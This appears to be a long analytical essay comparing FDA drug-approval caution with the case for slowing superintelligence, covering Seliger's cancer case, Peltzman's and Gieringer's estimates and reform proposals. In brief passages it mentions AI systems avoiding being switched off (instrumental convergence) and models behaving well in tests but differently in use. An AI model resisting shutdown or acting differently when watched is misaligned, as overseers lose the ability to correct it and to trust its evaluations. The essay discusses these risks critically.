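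It is also unclear what people would say if asked about this trade-off. Haggstrom is sure that the average person would find it absurd to be offered a life of 1,000 years in exchange for even a 1% chance that AI kills them in 2030. Barnett imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone now alive enjoys a century of utopia and then dies painlessly, leaving the world to sentient aliens. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and dies in pain, but a new set of humans carries on the species. He suspects that most people would choose the first, which suggests to him that they care much more about themselves and their families than about humanity. Neither man offers survey evidence, and their guesses are compatible, since people may care little about the species in the abstract and still refuse to risk their children's lives for a cure for ageing.

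Haggstrom makes a similar complaint about Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes many ways advanced AI could go terribly wrong but, by Haggstrom's account, still insists that pressing ahead is the only option. Haggstrom took its stirring final paragraph as a sign that Amodei might launch superintelligence without asking the rest of us.

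Haggstrom also faults the way Amodei dismissed instrumental convergence, the theory that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with most goals. Amodei said that years of building AI systems had made him sceptical of such tidy reasoning. Haggstrom thinks that if this experience shows why the danger is smaller, Amodei should explain how. That seems fair, because the people whose lives are at stake can't inspect his experience themselves.

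### An FDA for AI

When people propose that an agency decide which AI systems are safe enough to release, critics of drug approval can reply that medicine has such an agency and that its caution harms sick people. Shapira moderated a debate on the subject, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, in late 2025. Tegmark is an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, where Javorsky works. Ball is a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

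Tegmark wants safety standards like those for drugs. Before releasing a powerful system, a company would have to convince independent experts that its harms were acceptably small. The law would list outcomes that society will not accept, such as a system that teaches terrorists to make biological weapons or one that overthrows the government, and the company would have to show that its product would not cause them. Lawmakers would therefore not need to define superintelligence. He expects AI companies would then compete to meet the standard first, as drug companies do. Leading AI companies, by his rough estimate, spend about 1% of their budgets on safety, whereas drug companies spend far more because the first to meet the standard makes the money.

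Ball doubts that a regulator could approve anything so general. Aviation officials ask a manufacturer for specific statements about a plane's parts, down to the chemistry of the turbines, rather than proof that it will never crash. Nobody knows what the equivalent statements would be for a system that drafts contracts, writes software and does science. An agency with powers broad enough to cover all that would attract every group that AI threatens, and Ball imagines a panel of union representatives and other interested parties blocking a useful model because it would eliminate jobs.

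Ball also thinks approval systems preserve the assumptions of the period that created them. The FDA's trials measure average effects across large groups of patients. That suits a disease that is much the same in everyone, but he argues that cancer differs from person to person and that treatment now needs to be personal. The people who run big trials have an interest in keeping things as they are. Ball would reform the FDA deeply but not abolish it. For AI, he would let the courts deal with harms as they appear and write standards gradually from experience. Meanwhile, governments could guard physical bottlenecks, for example by making DNA synthesis companies check their orders for pathogens.

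Tegmark replied that learning from accidents was the right approach for cars and fire, but stops working once a technology is so powerful that one mistake is too many. Nobody proposes, for example, to allow the open sale of hydrogen bombs and regulate them only after the first nuclear winter. Ball partly agreed, saying that if a company's model caused a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, lawsuits would bankrupt the company and leave most of the damage uncompensated.

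Ball and Tegmark differ mainly about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Ball put the chance of AI systems taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark thought that losing control of AI was more than 90% likely without regulation. Ball even said that if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he would not worry about the outcome. He would not support such a law, however, and fears that a real one would never stay so narrow.

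Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, which he wrongly said left more than 100,000 American babies without arms or legs. Kelsey, a regulator, kept the drug off the American market by asking for evidence, and the toll elsewhere was about a tenth of Tegmark's figure. The true story supports his case better because it shows regulation preventing harm. It also supports his answer to Ball, who had said that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide would not have released their drug either if they had known what it would do.

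Whether the FDA's method would work for AI is a separate question from whether it is desirable. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists what approval regulation needs, meaning a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Drugs suit this system well. A molecule is easy to identify, and the firm behind it is usually well known. Reviewers know from decades of research which dangers to look for, such as liver damage, and trials include enough patients to estimate how often these occur. It is also hard to sell a new drug secretly, partly because insurers decide which drugs they will pay for.

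The most capable general AI models fit an approval system like the FDA's much less well. A customer can train a model further for a new purpose and so change its risks after approval. There is no complete list of possible harms, let alone of their probabilities. Testers tend to look for harms they have already imagined. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, financial regulators ran stress tests that did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also learn to behave well in tests but differently in use. Unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, an unreleased model could do harm if thieves stole it and ran it, so a regulator might have to step in before training begins. Even the FDA has trouble enforcing its demands after it approves a drug. Companies owed 85 follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later.

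Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for AI. Training the largest models takes so much computing power that regulators could detect it, and the cost may keep the number of developers small. Drug approval took most of a century to develop. During that time European countries, which once had looser rules, moved towards the American standard instead of weakening it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) similarly draws lessons from the FDA's history without treating it as a road map.

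The United States may now have an approval system for frontier AI, although nobody designed it as one. The Cato Institute (2026) argued in July that the White House's executive order on frontier AI had in practice created an "FDA for AI". By its account, officials evaluated models, and companies withheld them from the market and then released them again, without anybody knowing what had made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Cato opposes such vetting in general, but if its description is accurate, this is what one would expect from an approval process that lacks an agreed measure of risk.

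Some of the case against the FDA does apply to AI. Officials who approved AI systems would be blamed for a disaster but not for a delayed cure, just as drug reviewers are. Javorsky adds that the cost of compliance makes small drug companies dependent on large ones. Small AI companies already rely on technology giants for computing power, and a badly designed agency could deepen that dependence.

Yet officials feel pressure to refuse approval only when they can picture the harm. Congress tightened the drug laws in 1938 and 1962 in response to disasters. Carpenter and Ezell mention what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst thing on record. An agency that learns from scandals could easily be too strict about familiar dangers and too lax about unprecedented ones. The FDA's history therefore gives good reason to expect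 over-caution about ordinary uses of AI, but not about the risk of extinction.

### When one of the errors is final

Suppose a regulator can estimate q, the chance that a product is harmful, from the evidence so far. Let A be the loss from wrongful approval and R the loss from wrongful refusal. Approval is the better choice when

qA < (1 − q)R,

which is the same as q < R / (A + R). If the two losses are equal, the regulator should approve anything more likely to be good than harmful. If wrongful approval is 99 times worse, the chance of harm has to be below 1%.

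With most drugs, either kind of mistake does harm for a limited time. A bad drug hurts people until the FDA withdraws it, and refusing a good drug hurts people until the FDA approves it. Wrongful refusals also take longer to discover than wrongful approvals, so the complaint that the FDA is too cautious is strongest for these drugs.

If a mistaken approval kills everyone, nobody can withdraw it later. A can then no longer be calculated as deaths per month multiplied by the months it takes to notice the mistake, although R still can, as long as somebody can lift the refusal later. The acceptable q is therefore much lower, and further testing is more valuable because a refusal leaves time to act on the results.

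This argument does not apply to a product whose worst failure is local and correctable. A program that reads X-rays may miss tumours, but a hospital can check its results and stop using it. Tegmark would leave such tools to ordinary liability law. His examples are AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and self-driving cars, which he believes could soon save more than a million lives a year. For these products, A and R are again of similar size, and strict rules would produce the wrongful refusals that critics of the FDA complain about. Carpenter and Ezell likewise warn that merely being able to imagine the end of the world does not justify the most restrictive rule available.

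It is hard to tell which systems are dangerous. A system with a narrow purpose is not necessarily safe. Ball pointed out that researchers already train language models on genetic sequences instead of text and can use them to simulate the evolution of more dangerous viruses. People may use a general chatbot almost entirely for homework and emails, yet it may still be able to help a terrorist. Some releases are also irreversible, even when the harm is limited, because nobody can recall software the way a company recalls a drug, as Javorsky observes. A sensible rule would therefore start with the worst harm a system could do and whether anyone could stop it afterwards. Under such a rule, a company with a better X-ray reader would not have to prove that its product won't cause human extinction.

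## The case for changing the rules first

If the complaint is that regulators are too slow, the obvious remedy is to change how they work. On this view, anyone tempted to accept a risk of extinction to escape bureaucracy should campaign against it first. The argument is about which to try first, so people can make it without deciding how many delayed cures would outweigh the end of humanity.

Doctors follow a similar order with an infected leg. They try antibiotics before they amputate, unless the infection is spreading so fast that the patient would die while they waited. In general, a dangerous measure should wait if three conditions hold:

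1. A safer measure exists that would achieve the same aim.
2. The safer measure has a fair chance of working.
3. Trying it first costs less than the risk it avoids.

The first condition limits whom the argument can persuade. Barnett and Bostrom hope for an end to ageing, so a better FDA would not be enough for them. The safer measure would have to be more ambitious, such as specialised AI for medical research.

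### Reasons not to despair yet

The former medical student who wanted to replace every hospital's staff thought the second condition did not hold, writing in a 2023 comment that without powerful AI, people would never build enough housing, balance the budget or research ageing seriously.

Mowshowitz saw no reason for such defeatism. Campaigners for more housing were winning some battles and gaining strength. There was some research on ageing, though less than he wanted, and he expected it to improve. The United States had balanced its budget as recently as the 1990s, and he wasn't sure why a balanced budget mattered.

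These examples show that "never" is too strong, but they are weak evidence about drug law. Thousands of local governments make housing rules, so reformers can win in one city and point to the results in the next, whereas a single federal agency approves drugs for the whole country. Research on ageing is also short of money and ideas, not just permission. The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 is a more relevant example. It gave some dying patients a legal route to unapproved drugs, though a law may not change much in practice.

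Mowshowitz added that he would take the risk too if he did not care whether humans existed after his death. He thought this was the real disagreement between them.

Another way to accept the gamble is to regard the machines as our descendants. The economist Robin Hanson, who does care what comes after him, takes this view. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, he objected to the word "extinction" for machines replacing biological humans, and asked whether our ancestors of a million years ago are extinct merely because we are so different from them. Mowshowitz replied that Hanson expects this change to take far less than a million years and to produce beings that mostly don't share our values. Hanson thought "mostly" was too strong.

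### Who bears the risk

Several other measures lie between writing to a senator and racing to build superintelligence. The table ranks them by how many people they endanger and whether those people agreed to the risk.

| Measure | Who suffers if it goes wrong | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying for better rules | Campaigners, who lose time, money or perhaps a career | Yes |
| Unapproved treatment for a dying patient who asks for it | Mainly that patient | Not for the patient, but others can refuse |
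| Faster approval of drugs | Patients who take less thoroughly tested drugs, often without knowing it | Yes, by withdrawing the drug |
| Abolishing the agency | Anyone who takes medicine | Yes, but rebuilding it would take years |
| Racing to superintelligence | Everyone, including people who object | Possibly never |

Even lobbying carries some risk for the people who do it. In *If you're involved in drug development and have first-hand knowledge*, the writer Jake Seliger appealed in 2023 for accounts of the FDA's slowness. He said many people who knew the agency well would complain only in private, because they feared it would punish them or their companies. He did not name them, so readers can't check whether the fear is justified. But if the people who know most keep quiet, legislators will hear a weaker case for reform than they should.

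A person who has given up on lobbying can still try several other measures before the one in the last row. The second row deserves a closer look because Seliger's own case is so often cited in arguments against the FDA.

### A dying man's right to choose

Doctors found a tumour on Seliger's tongue in 2022. Surgery and radiation failed to stop it, and in May 2023 surgeons removed his whole tongue. Two months later a scan showed new tumours in his neck and possibly his lungs. In *I am dying of squamous cell carcinoma*, Seliger (2023) wrote that he had weeks or months left and that the FDA's caution was keeping experimental mRNA cancer vaccines from people like him. He argued that patients with no route to a cure were "risking essentially nothing" and should have a much stronger "right to try".

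Readers pointed out that a right to try already existed. It lets patients take a drug but does not oblige anyone to supply it, and readers disagreed about why it had helped so few people. One blamed drug companies' fear of lawsuits, but another quoted the 2018 law, which protects companies from liability except for serious misconduct such as gross negligence. A third thought companies feared retaliation from the FDA.

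His wife, Bess Stillman, a physician, ran into the same difficulty at a hospital. Stillman (2025) described it in testimony to New Hampshire legislators considering a bill to widen access to experimental treatment. Seliger had not responded to Keytruda, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer. In a melanoma trial, 40% of patients like him began to respond after receiving gut bacteria from another person's stool. Stillman found a donor who had done well on Keytruda and a specialist who was willing to try the transplant. The specialist first insisted on approval from the hospital's ethics board and the FDA, then refused to use that donor, and finally backed out. Stillman blamed the specialist's fear of lawsuits and professional censure as well as the red tape, so reforming the FDA alone would not have removed every obstacle.

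Some of the obstacles had little to do with approval. Seliger later wrote in *What if things go right with the carcinoma treatment?* that Keytruda was the only promising drug he knew of in July 2023. At least three others were in trials, and his oncologist either didn't know about them or didn't tell him. The couple then found twenty trial sites, but only eight would screen him by video, and only while he was in the same state as the site. States had suspended that restriction during the pandemic and since brought it back. At his seventh screening he got a place in a trial of petosemtamab in San Diego. Stillman asked legislators to let patients be screened and sign consent forms remotely, which would make trials easier to join without lowering the standard of evidence for any drug.

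Petosemtamab stopped the cancer's growth almost at once. Seliger went for walks, visited the gym and began writing a book with Stillman, who became pregnant with their daughter. The drug eventually failed, and he moved to another trial in April 2024. That July, Seliger (2024) wrote ruefully of how smart he and Stillman had felt when they arranged extra radiation to go with it. He died before their daughter could know him.

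That extra year supports his complaint, because an experimental drug gave it to him and he nearly missed the trial. But he was wrong to think he was risking nothing, because a drug that killed him within days in July 2023 would have taken away a year that turned out to matter a great deal. Patients with a grim prognosis have less to lose than healthy people, but their doctors are often unsure how much less. Access outside trials could also harm later patients if fewer people joined the trials that show whether a drug works. Seliger thought experiments on patients like him would advance medicine, which is true if doctors record the results.

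None of this is a strong reason to overrule a competent adult who knows the odds, since the risk falls mostly on the person who chooses it. Seliger asked for permission to endanger himself, so his case lends very little support to racing for superintelligence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Jake Seliger*, he spent the last year of his life advocating to improve the system for other patients.

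### How far reform should go

Some critics would rather abolish the FDA than repair it. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued in *Beyond "Abolish The FDA"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that abolition would break much of the rest of American medicine, even though he is as angry with the agency as any of those critics. Marginal Revolution's *The FDA Is Still Much Too Strict* (2021) quotes him as saying that its Covid failures were typical and that it does things "exactly this stupid and destructive" every hour of every day.

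Doctors who are sued over a drug they prescribed can tell the court that the FDA had approved it. If the FDA were abolished, they would lose that defence. Alexander thinks cautious doctors would then stick to the drugs they already used, and it might be harder for new drugs to reach patients than it is now. Someone else would have to inspect drug factories. Insurers, who generally have to cover approved drugs, would need another way to decide what to pay for. And if abolition also ended the need for prescriptions, shops could sell warfarin, a blood thinner that can make people bleed to death if they get the dose slightly wrong.

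His deeper worry is that doctors would lack good evidence about which drugs work. Suppose one company develops an effective Alzheimer's drug, tests it properly and charges $10,000, while another mixes random foods, manipulates a small study and charges $50. Alexander suspects that many doctors would prescribe whichever drug came with better promotional gifts. Even careful doctors would struggle to tell which drug worked, because companies run large, fairly honest trials mainly to satisfy the FDA. Private certifiers could in theory take over, but he notes that none has come close for dietary supplements, which companies can already sell without proving that they work.

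Maxwell Tabarrok (2023), not the economist Alex Tabarrok, replied in *Contra Scott on Abolishing the FDA*. He would keep prescriptions and let the FDA go on testing and labelling drugs, but companies could sell a drug without proving that it works. Unapproved drugs would carry a large red label. Insurers could still follow the FDA's list, or one drawn up by another part of the health department. To gather evidence, he suggested that officials test drugs already in use, or that the government spend the FDA's budget on public trials.

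Tabarrok's best evidence is off-label prescribing, in which a doctor prescribes an approved drug for a disease the FDA never approved it for. About a fifth of American prescriptions are off-label, and more than half of doctors write some. For example, doctors gave depressed patients ketamine, which the FDA had approved only for other uses. So fear of lawsuits does not stop doctors from judging for themselves whether a drug works.

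A commenter replied that off-label drugs have already passed the FDA's safety tests, and accused Tabarrok of a "motte and bailey", which means retreating to a modest claim when a bolder one is challenged. The modest claim was that the agency should lose its power to demand proof of efficacy, and the bolder one was that it should lose all its power over drugs. Tabarrok said he was defending only the first, but he had also written that the agency should not be able to prevent anyone from taking a drug. Off-label prescribing supports only the modest claim, which would return the law roughly to where it stood before 1962. Science-Based Medicine's *MAHA vs. the FDA* defends the 1962 standard and finds it hard to believe that Congress ever required less.

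It is also unclear how much testing the modest version would save. Another of Tabarrok's readers argued that safety can be harder to prove than efficacy, because a patient might want a drug that cures 5% of people but refuse one that kills 1%. This is true of some drugs. If a disease is always fatal and a drug cures 5% of patients, a trial of 60 people has about a 95% chance of producing at least one survivor. To be 95% confident that the drug kills fewer than 1%, researchers would have to give it to about 300 patients without it killing any. But proving that a drug prevents some heart attacks can take thousands of patients, because most of them would not have had an attack anyway. Dropping the efficacy requirement would therefore save the most testing on drugs for common, slow diseases, which Seliger was content to let the FDA test for as long as it liked.

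Tabarrok cites surgery as evidence that medicine can manage without such a regulator. Nobody needs the FDA's permission to perform a new operation. In *Surgery works well without the FDA*, he argues that competition, insurers, hospital lawyers and ethics boards keep surgeons in check. He later said that a reply by Alex Telford, another writer on progress, had made him less confident in the comparison. One difference is that a surgeon operates on one patient at a time and often sees the result within days, while a company can sell a useless pill to millions before anyone notices.

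Alexander would make two smaller changes. Companies could sell synthetic chemicals under the loose rules that now apply to natural supplements. More than half of Americans take these supplements, and very few are seriously injured. The FDA could also create a category of experimental drugs that have passed only safety tests. Doctors could prescribe them, but insurers would not have to pay. Ideally, companies would use the income to fund full trials, though Alexander fears that a good drug sold as a supplement might stay one forever, ignored by most doctors.

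Tabarrok's plan is bolder, but he sets aside whether it could pass Congress. Alexander chose his proposals partly because he thinks they have some chance of passing. The last-resort principle favours trying Alexander's proposals first, because a failed experiment with a new category of drugs would leave the ordinary route to approval in place.

### Speeding up most things and slowing one

Reformers who worry about AI can combine looser rules for housing, energy and medicine with strict ones for the few AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. Participants in a 2023 debate about pausing AI broadly agreed on how the strict rules might work. Governments would ban models trained with more computing power than some limit, such as the amount used for GPT-4, and track advanced chips to enforce the ban. Developers could keep building smaller models and finding new uses for them.

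Any such limit on computing power will soon look out of date, because developers learn to do more with less. *Ninety-five theses on AI* warns that restricting capabilities that are already widespread or cheap to reproduce is pointless, and that limits on open-source AI could slow the spread of defences. Selective slowing therefore has to focus on systems that are still rare and expensive.

Alexander shows how someone can want both halves of this policy. In 2023 he put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%. He also thought it more likely than not that a world without AI would be dead or in steep decline within a century. He still favoured short, well-designed pauses, because they could reduce the risk from AI without adding much to the risk of decline. A critic called his evidence for the decline "incredibly slender", and without that prediction the case for slowing AI is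 stronger.

Mowshowitz thinks some accelerationists reject selective slowing because they believe progress can only speed up or slow down as a whole, and that civilisation will prosper if it speeds up and die if it slows down. They might accept a narrow exception for AI in principle, but they think politics can't handle anything so subtle, so any warning about AI will end up slowing progress in general. One of Mowshowitz's readers replied that most people already want rules on superweapons and don't regard such rules as an attack on progress.

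Another, more pessimistic reader argued that people in rich countries have become so comfortable that they fear any risk, and that speeding up housing or medicine would require too many of them to agree. In this reader's view, AI could still advance because one person can write software in a basement, so regulating it would block the last remaining path to progress.

However, it isn't practical to train the largest models in a basement. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that when regulation crushes a centre of innovation, the work typically doesn't move to another country. Innovation depends on skilled people, investors and the rule of law, and countries that flout international rules rarely have these. Copying an existing technology is much easier, so slowing development works best before anyone has built the dangerous system.

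*We can prevent progress* asks why people think technology can't be slowed when funding, costs and regulation plainly affect it. It includes a researcher's complaint that dealing with an ethics board and related rules accounted for perhaps more than half of a project's effort. Critics of the FDA can hardly deny that rules slow research, since that is their main complaint. If they think rules won't slow AI, they need to explain why it differs from medicine, such as the military and commercial rivalry that Monroe describes.

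### Smarter people instead of smarter machines

On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose the more ambitious alternative of making some humans more intelligent and having them work on alignment. They think that people could in principle solve alignment but that today's researchers are nowhere near clever or careful enough.

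Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they had found the way to make gold. Most scientists learn of such mistakes only when an experiment fails, but the two argue that the first serious failure with superintelligence could kill everyone. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, and they hope that people one or two steps beyond him would notice their own wishful thinking and expect an idea to work only when it really would.

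AI companies might prefer to have AI systems do the research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system clever enough to solve the problem would be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Enhanced humans would still have human emotions and motives. A group of them might try to seize power, but Yudkowsky and Soares think good institutions and a slow increase in intelligence could make that risk manageable. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same website, adds that many more brilliant people would also speed up medicine, which would weaken the case for rushing to build superintelligence.

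In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, Beren (2025) doubts that the human route is safer. The typical plan is to select embryos for intelligence over many rounds in the laboratory, perhaps until the resulting people had IQs of 300 or more. Beren describes such people as effectively a successor species. The further enhancement goes, the less we can rely on these people to think as we do, so the objection is weaker against the more modest improvements that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

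Time is a bigger difficulty. A child born from a selected embryo next year would need over two decades to become a researcher. In the discussion of *New cause area*, a proposal to fund work on human intelligence, a commenter objected that this would be too late if AI as capable as humans arrived within 15 years, and that working on alignment itself seemed more direct. The commenter saw some merit in the proposal's counterargument that bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still help if AI were 40 or 50 years away.

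Yudkowsky and Soares agree that human enhancement can't win a race. They want governments to stop frontier AI development first and give the enhanced researchers years or decades to work. They say it is very uncertain whether this plan would succeed, and they recommend exploring others. In line with the last-resort principle, one participant in another discussion of their idea suggested first trying a much longer training programme for ordinary researchers, since most study for only five or six years before starting work.

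People who have given up on the FDA would find little comfort in new reproductive technology, because it would need regulators' permission too. Sick people would also go on dying while the children born through it grew up.

### Whether the sick can wait

People will die while reformers campaign, and applying the third condition means counting those deaths. Reformers therefore need some idea of when to admit defeat. Otherwise "try reform first" could mean waiting forever, and a critic who has watched campaigns fail for forty years can fairly ask how many more decades reformers need. Admitting defeat would not, however, reduce the risk from superintelligence.

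The deaths also count against reform only if reform delays something, and lobbying Congress does not slow AI laboratories. A patient with weeks to live can't wait for Congress to act or for superintelligence. An open place in a clinical trial would help that patient more than anything else in this dispute.

Another objection is that the people who build AI cannot change drug law, since a programmer may know nothing about Congress. This is a good answer to anyone who says programmers should become lobbyists instead, but it does not show that the rest of society should accept the danger. A chemist's inability to fix a slow hospital would not entitle him to test explosives next door to it. Investors such as Thiel and Andreessen are also better placed than most programmers to change the law, since they can pay for campaigns as well as companies.

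People can lobby for reform while others work on most kinds of AI. A company can build software that reads X-rays while Stillman asks legislators for remote screening. Superintelligence does require a choice, because everyone is exposed to the danger as soon as someone builds it, however well the campaign for drug reform is going. If laboratories build it before the rules change, nobody will find out whether reform would have been enough.

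## How many lives slow drug approval costs

To count the deaths that regulatory delay causes, researchers would need to know when each drug would have arrived under different rules and how many patients it would have saved. Nobody can observe either, so they rely on comparisons. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which argues that the FDA does more harm than good, uses three: the United States before and after the 1962 law, the United States and other countries, and the approved and off-label uses of drugs. The best-known numbers come from the first two.

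### The drugs that stopped coming

Companies brought an average of 41.5 wholly new drugs a year to the American market from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, after Congress began to require proof that drugs work. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to work out how much of the fall the law had caused.

The economist Sam Peltzman modeled what companies would have done without the law. He assumed that they introduce more drugs when prescriptions and spending on doctors are rising, and fewer when the market already has plenty. He fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962, then fed in the actual sales figures for later years. It predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but companies had introduced only about 16. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law. A comparison with Britain seemed to support him. Americans got 1.13 new drugs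 for every one in Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 in 1966–71.

Peltzman doubted that the 25 drugs lost each year were all useless. If advertising had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors gained experience with them, but sales hardly fell. He estimated that patients were losing $300–400 million a year in consumer surplus, the amount by which a product's value to its buyers exceeds what they pay for it. They were saving at most $100–150 million by avoiding ineffective drugs, and probably less than half of that. They were also paying about $50 million more because old drugs faced less competition. He compared the overall effect to a tax of 5 to 10% on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

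Fifteen years of data are a weak basis for a forecast, and the slump may have had other causes. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, notes that it began some months before the law took effect and that other countries had one too. The thalidomide disaster may also have made companies voluntarily more careful. Gieringer is critical of the FDA, so the criticism carries some weight. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in a comment also called *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, had already challenged Peltzman in the journal that published his paper.

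Peltzman's claim that the law did not improve the quality of new drugs is weaker than it looks. He relied partly on ratings by experts at the American Medical Association. By his reading, 16 of the 80 rated drugs introduced in 1960–62 (20%) were of doubtful use, inferior to an existing drug, or no better and more expensive, compared with 9 of the 94 introduced in 1964–70 (just under 10%). Peltzman discounted this drop because a gap that size would arise by chance about 7% of the time, slightly more than researchers usually accept, and because wasted spending was still about the same fraction of the benefit from new drugs. But with so few drugs, a real improvement could easily fall short of statistical significance.

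Above all, he measured the cost in dollars rather than lives, and he left the law's effect on safety to a longer study. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) nonetheless reported the $300–400 million as a cost "in terms of sickness and death". Sales are a poor guide to how much sickness or death a drug prevents. A popular tranquilliser can earn more than a drug that saves a few thousand people, and Gieringer points out that worthless patent medicines were once extremely profitable.

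### What Europeans had first

In the 1970s, the researchers William Wardell and Louis Lasagna found that American doctors had fewer potentially valuable new drugs available to them than British doctors did. According to Gieringer, government auditors later found that four out of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster than the United States.

Wardell's best-known figure is his estimate that practolol, a beta blocker sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But early access to the drug also harmed patients. British patients had used it for a total of 250,000 patient-years before anyone discovered its side effects, and about 1,000 of them filed claims. The manufacturer never applied to sell practolol in the United States, so the estimate does not measure the effect of any FDA decision about the drug, though the agency's strict rules may have discouraged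 the company from applying.

Timolol, another beta blocker, is a firmer case because the FDA did decide on it. A published trial showed that it prevented deaths from second heart attacks, and the agency approved it for that use seven months later, in November 1981. The FDA itself estimated that timolol would save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. Gieringer calculates that 4,000 to 5,800 people died unnecessarily during those seven months. He adds that Wardell saw evidence for this use of beta blockers as early as 1974. If the FDA should have acted then, the delay lasted seven years and 45,000 to 70,000 people died because of it.

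The larger figure depends on the generous assumptions that doctors would have trusted the early evidence from 1974 and that nearly every suitable patient would have started treatment at once. As Gieringer himself mentions, doctors were free to prescribe propranolol, an older beta blocker already on sale, to heart attack survivors, but few seem to have done so. The missing approval probably discouraged them, but they may also have held back because they doubted that the treatment worked, and only a good trial could remove that doubt.

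### Deaths on both sides

Gieringer then estimated the deaths from delay across the whole of medicine. He looked at 11 causes of death that had declined between 1950 and 1977. With the help of doctors and pharmacologists, he guessed how much of each decline was due to drugs introduced since 1950. The total was 50 to 102 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people, mostly from high blood pressure and stroke.

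In a population of 200 million, that is 100,000 to 204,000 lives saved a year by the end of the period. If each of those drugs had arrived a year later, the country would have lost one year of its benefit. Those losses add up to the same number of lives spread over 27 years, or 37,000 to 76,000 a decade. The lower figure drops to 32,000 if tuberculosis is excluded, since the most important drugs for it arrived before 1950. The FDA took 8 to 19 months to approve important drugs. An 8-month delay at the lowest rate (32,000 lives a decade for each year of delay) gives 21,000 lives lost a decade, and a 19-month delay at the highest rate (76,000) gives 120,000.

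To estimate the benefit of the FDA's strictness, Gieringer listed the new-drug disasters from 1950 to 1980 that killed or disabled at least 100 people. Worldwide, they caused about 5,100 deaths and 18,000 disabling injuries, mostly in countries with looser rules. If Americans had suffered at the same rate as people in other developed countries, another 1,000 would have died and 8,000 would have been injured. He estimates that the FDA's strictness prevents about 5,000 casualties a decade, or 10,000 in the worst case. He thinks even this may overstate the benefit, because thalidomide was the only major disaster the agency averted, and it did so partly by luck. Thirteen of 22 later animal experiments failed to show that thalidomide harms unborn children.

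Several of his assumptions overstate the harm from delay. He counts the whole review as lost time, although the FDA needs some of that time to read the data. Most of the lives in his total came from drugs approved before 1962, when the FDA was quick, so he is assuming that later drugs brought progress at the same rate. Patients also sometimes went without effective treatment long after drugs were approved. In the early 1960s, only 12% of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control, although the drugs had been on sale for years. The figure rose to 45% or more only after a public education campaign in the early 1970s.

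Other choices make delay look less harmful. Gieringer leaves out drug loss and people whom a drug would have saved from a crippling stroke rather than from death.

The casualty figures are the weakest part. They mix deaths with injuries and, worse, include only the disasters that somebody noticed. Doctors noticed thalidomide's harm because babies are very rarely born without arms. If a drug slightly raises the risk of something common, such as a heart attack, it can kill many more people than thalidomide harmed, and each death will look like an ordinary one. Deaths from wrongful approvals can therefore go unnoticed, just as deaths from slow approvals can.

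### A vaccine six months sooner

*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) looks at two cases in which the harm from delay is easier to see. One is generic drugs, copies of drugs whose patents have run out. The original has already passed its trials, so there is little left to learn about whether the drug works, yet in 2015 the FDA took a median of 42 months to approve a copy. The delay harms patients mostly through higher prices.

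The other case is the Covid-19 vaccines. Unlike with Peltzman's 25 missing drugs a year, we know which disease they target. Casey Mulligan, an economist at the University of Chicago, considers a hypothetical six-month delay. If Covid kills 500,000 Americans a year and a vaccine prevents 90% of those deaths, the delay leads to 225,000 more deaths. He values each life lost at $2.1 million instead of the usual $10 million or so, because the people who died of Covid had on average only about 4 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, years of life weighted by how good they are) ahead of them, compared with 19 for the general population. The total loss is $0.47 trillion. In a second calculation, Mulligan assumes an earlier vaccine would prevent between a third and two thirds of deaths, and he adds the cost of everything people gave up to avoid infection. That raises the loss to between $0.7 trillion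 and $2.1 trillion.

Six months is his illustration, not a measurement of the FDA's delay. Part of the real delay is easier to isolate. Pfizer and Moderna announced interim trial results in November 2020, and Americans got their first doses about six weeks later. *The FDA's Invisible Graveyard During the Pandemic*, an article in the student newspaper The Villanovan, cites an estimate by the mathematician Claus Kadelka that starting vaccinations earlier in nursing homes alone would have saved 6,000 to 10,000 lives. The companies already had strong evidence in November that the vaccines worked, so the wait produced little new knowledge about efficacy.

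Mulligan also argues that delay drives people to untested substitutes. While Americans waited for a vaccine, they closed schools, and a fifth of adults skipped or put off medical care for serious problems. They also took each other's temperatures until good Covid tests were available. No one had to prove to the FDA that any of this was safe or effective. The general point is right, because patients who can't get a new drug usually do something else, which may be worse. But school closures are a poor example. Most states closed their schools on 16 March 2020, the day Moderna injected its first volunteer. Even the most lenient agency couldn't have had a vaccine ready by then, so faster approval could only have helped schools reopen sooner.

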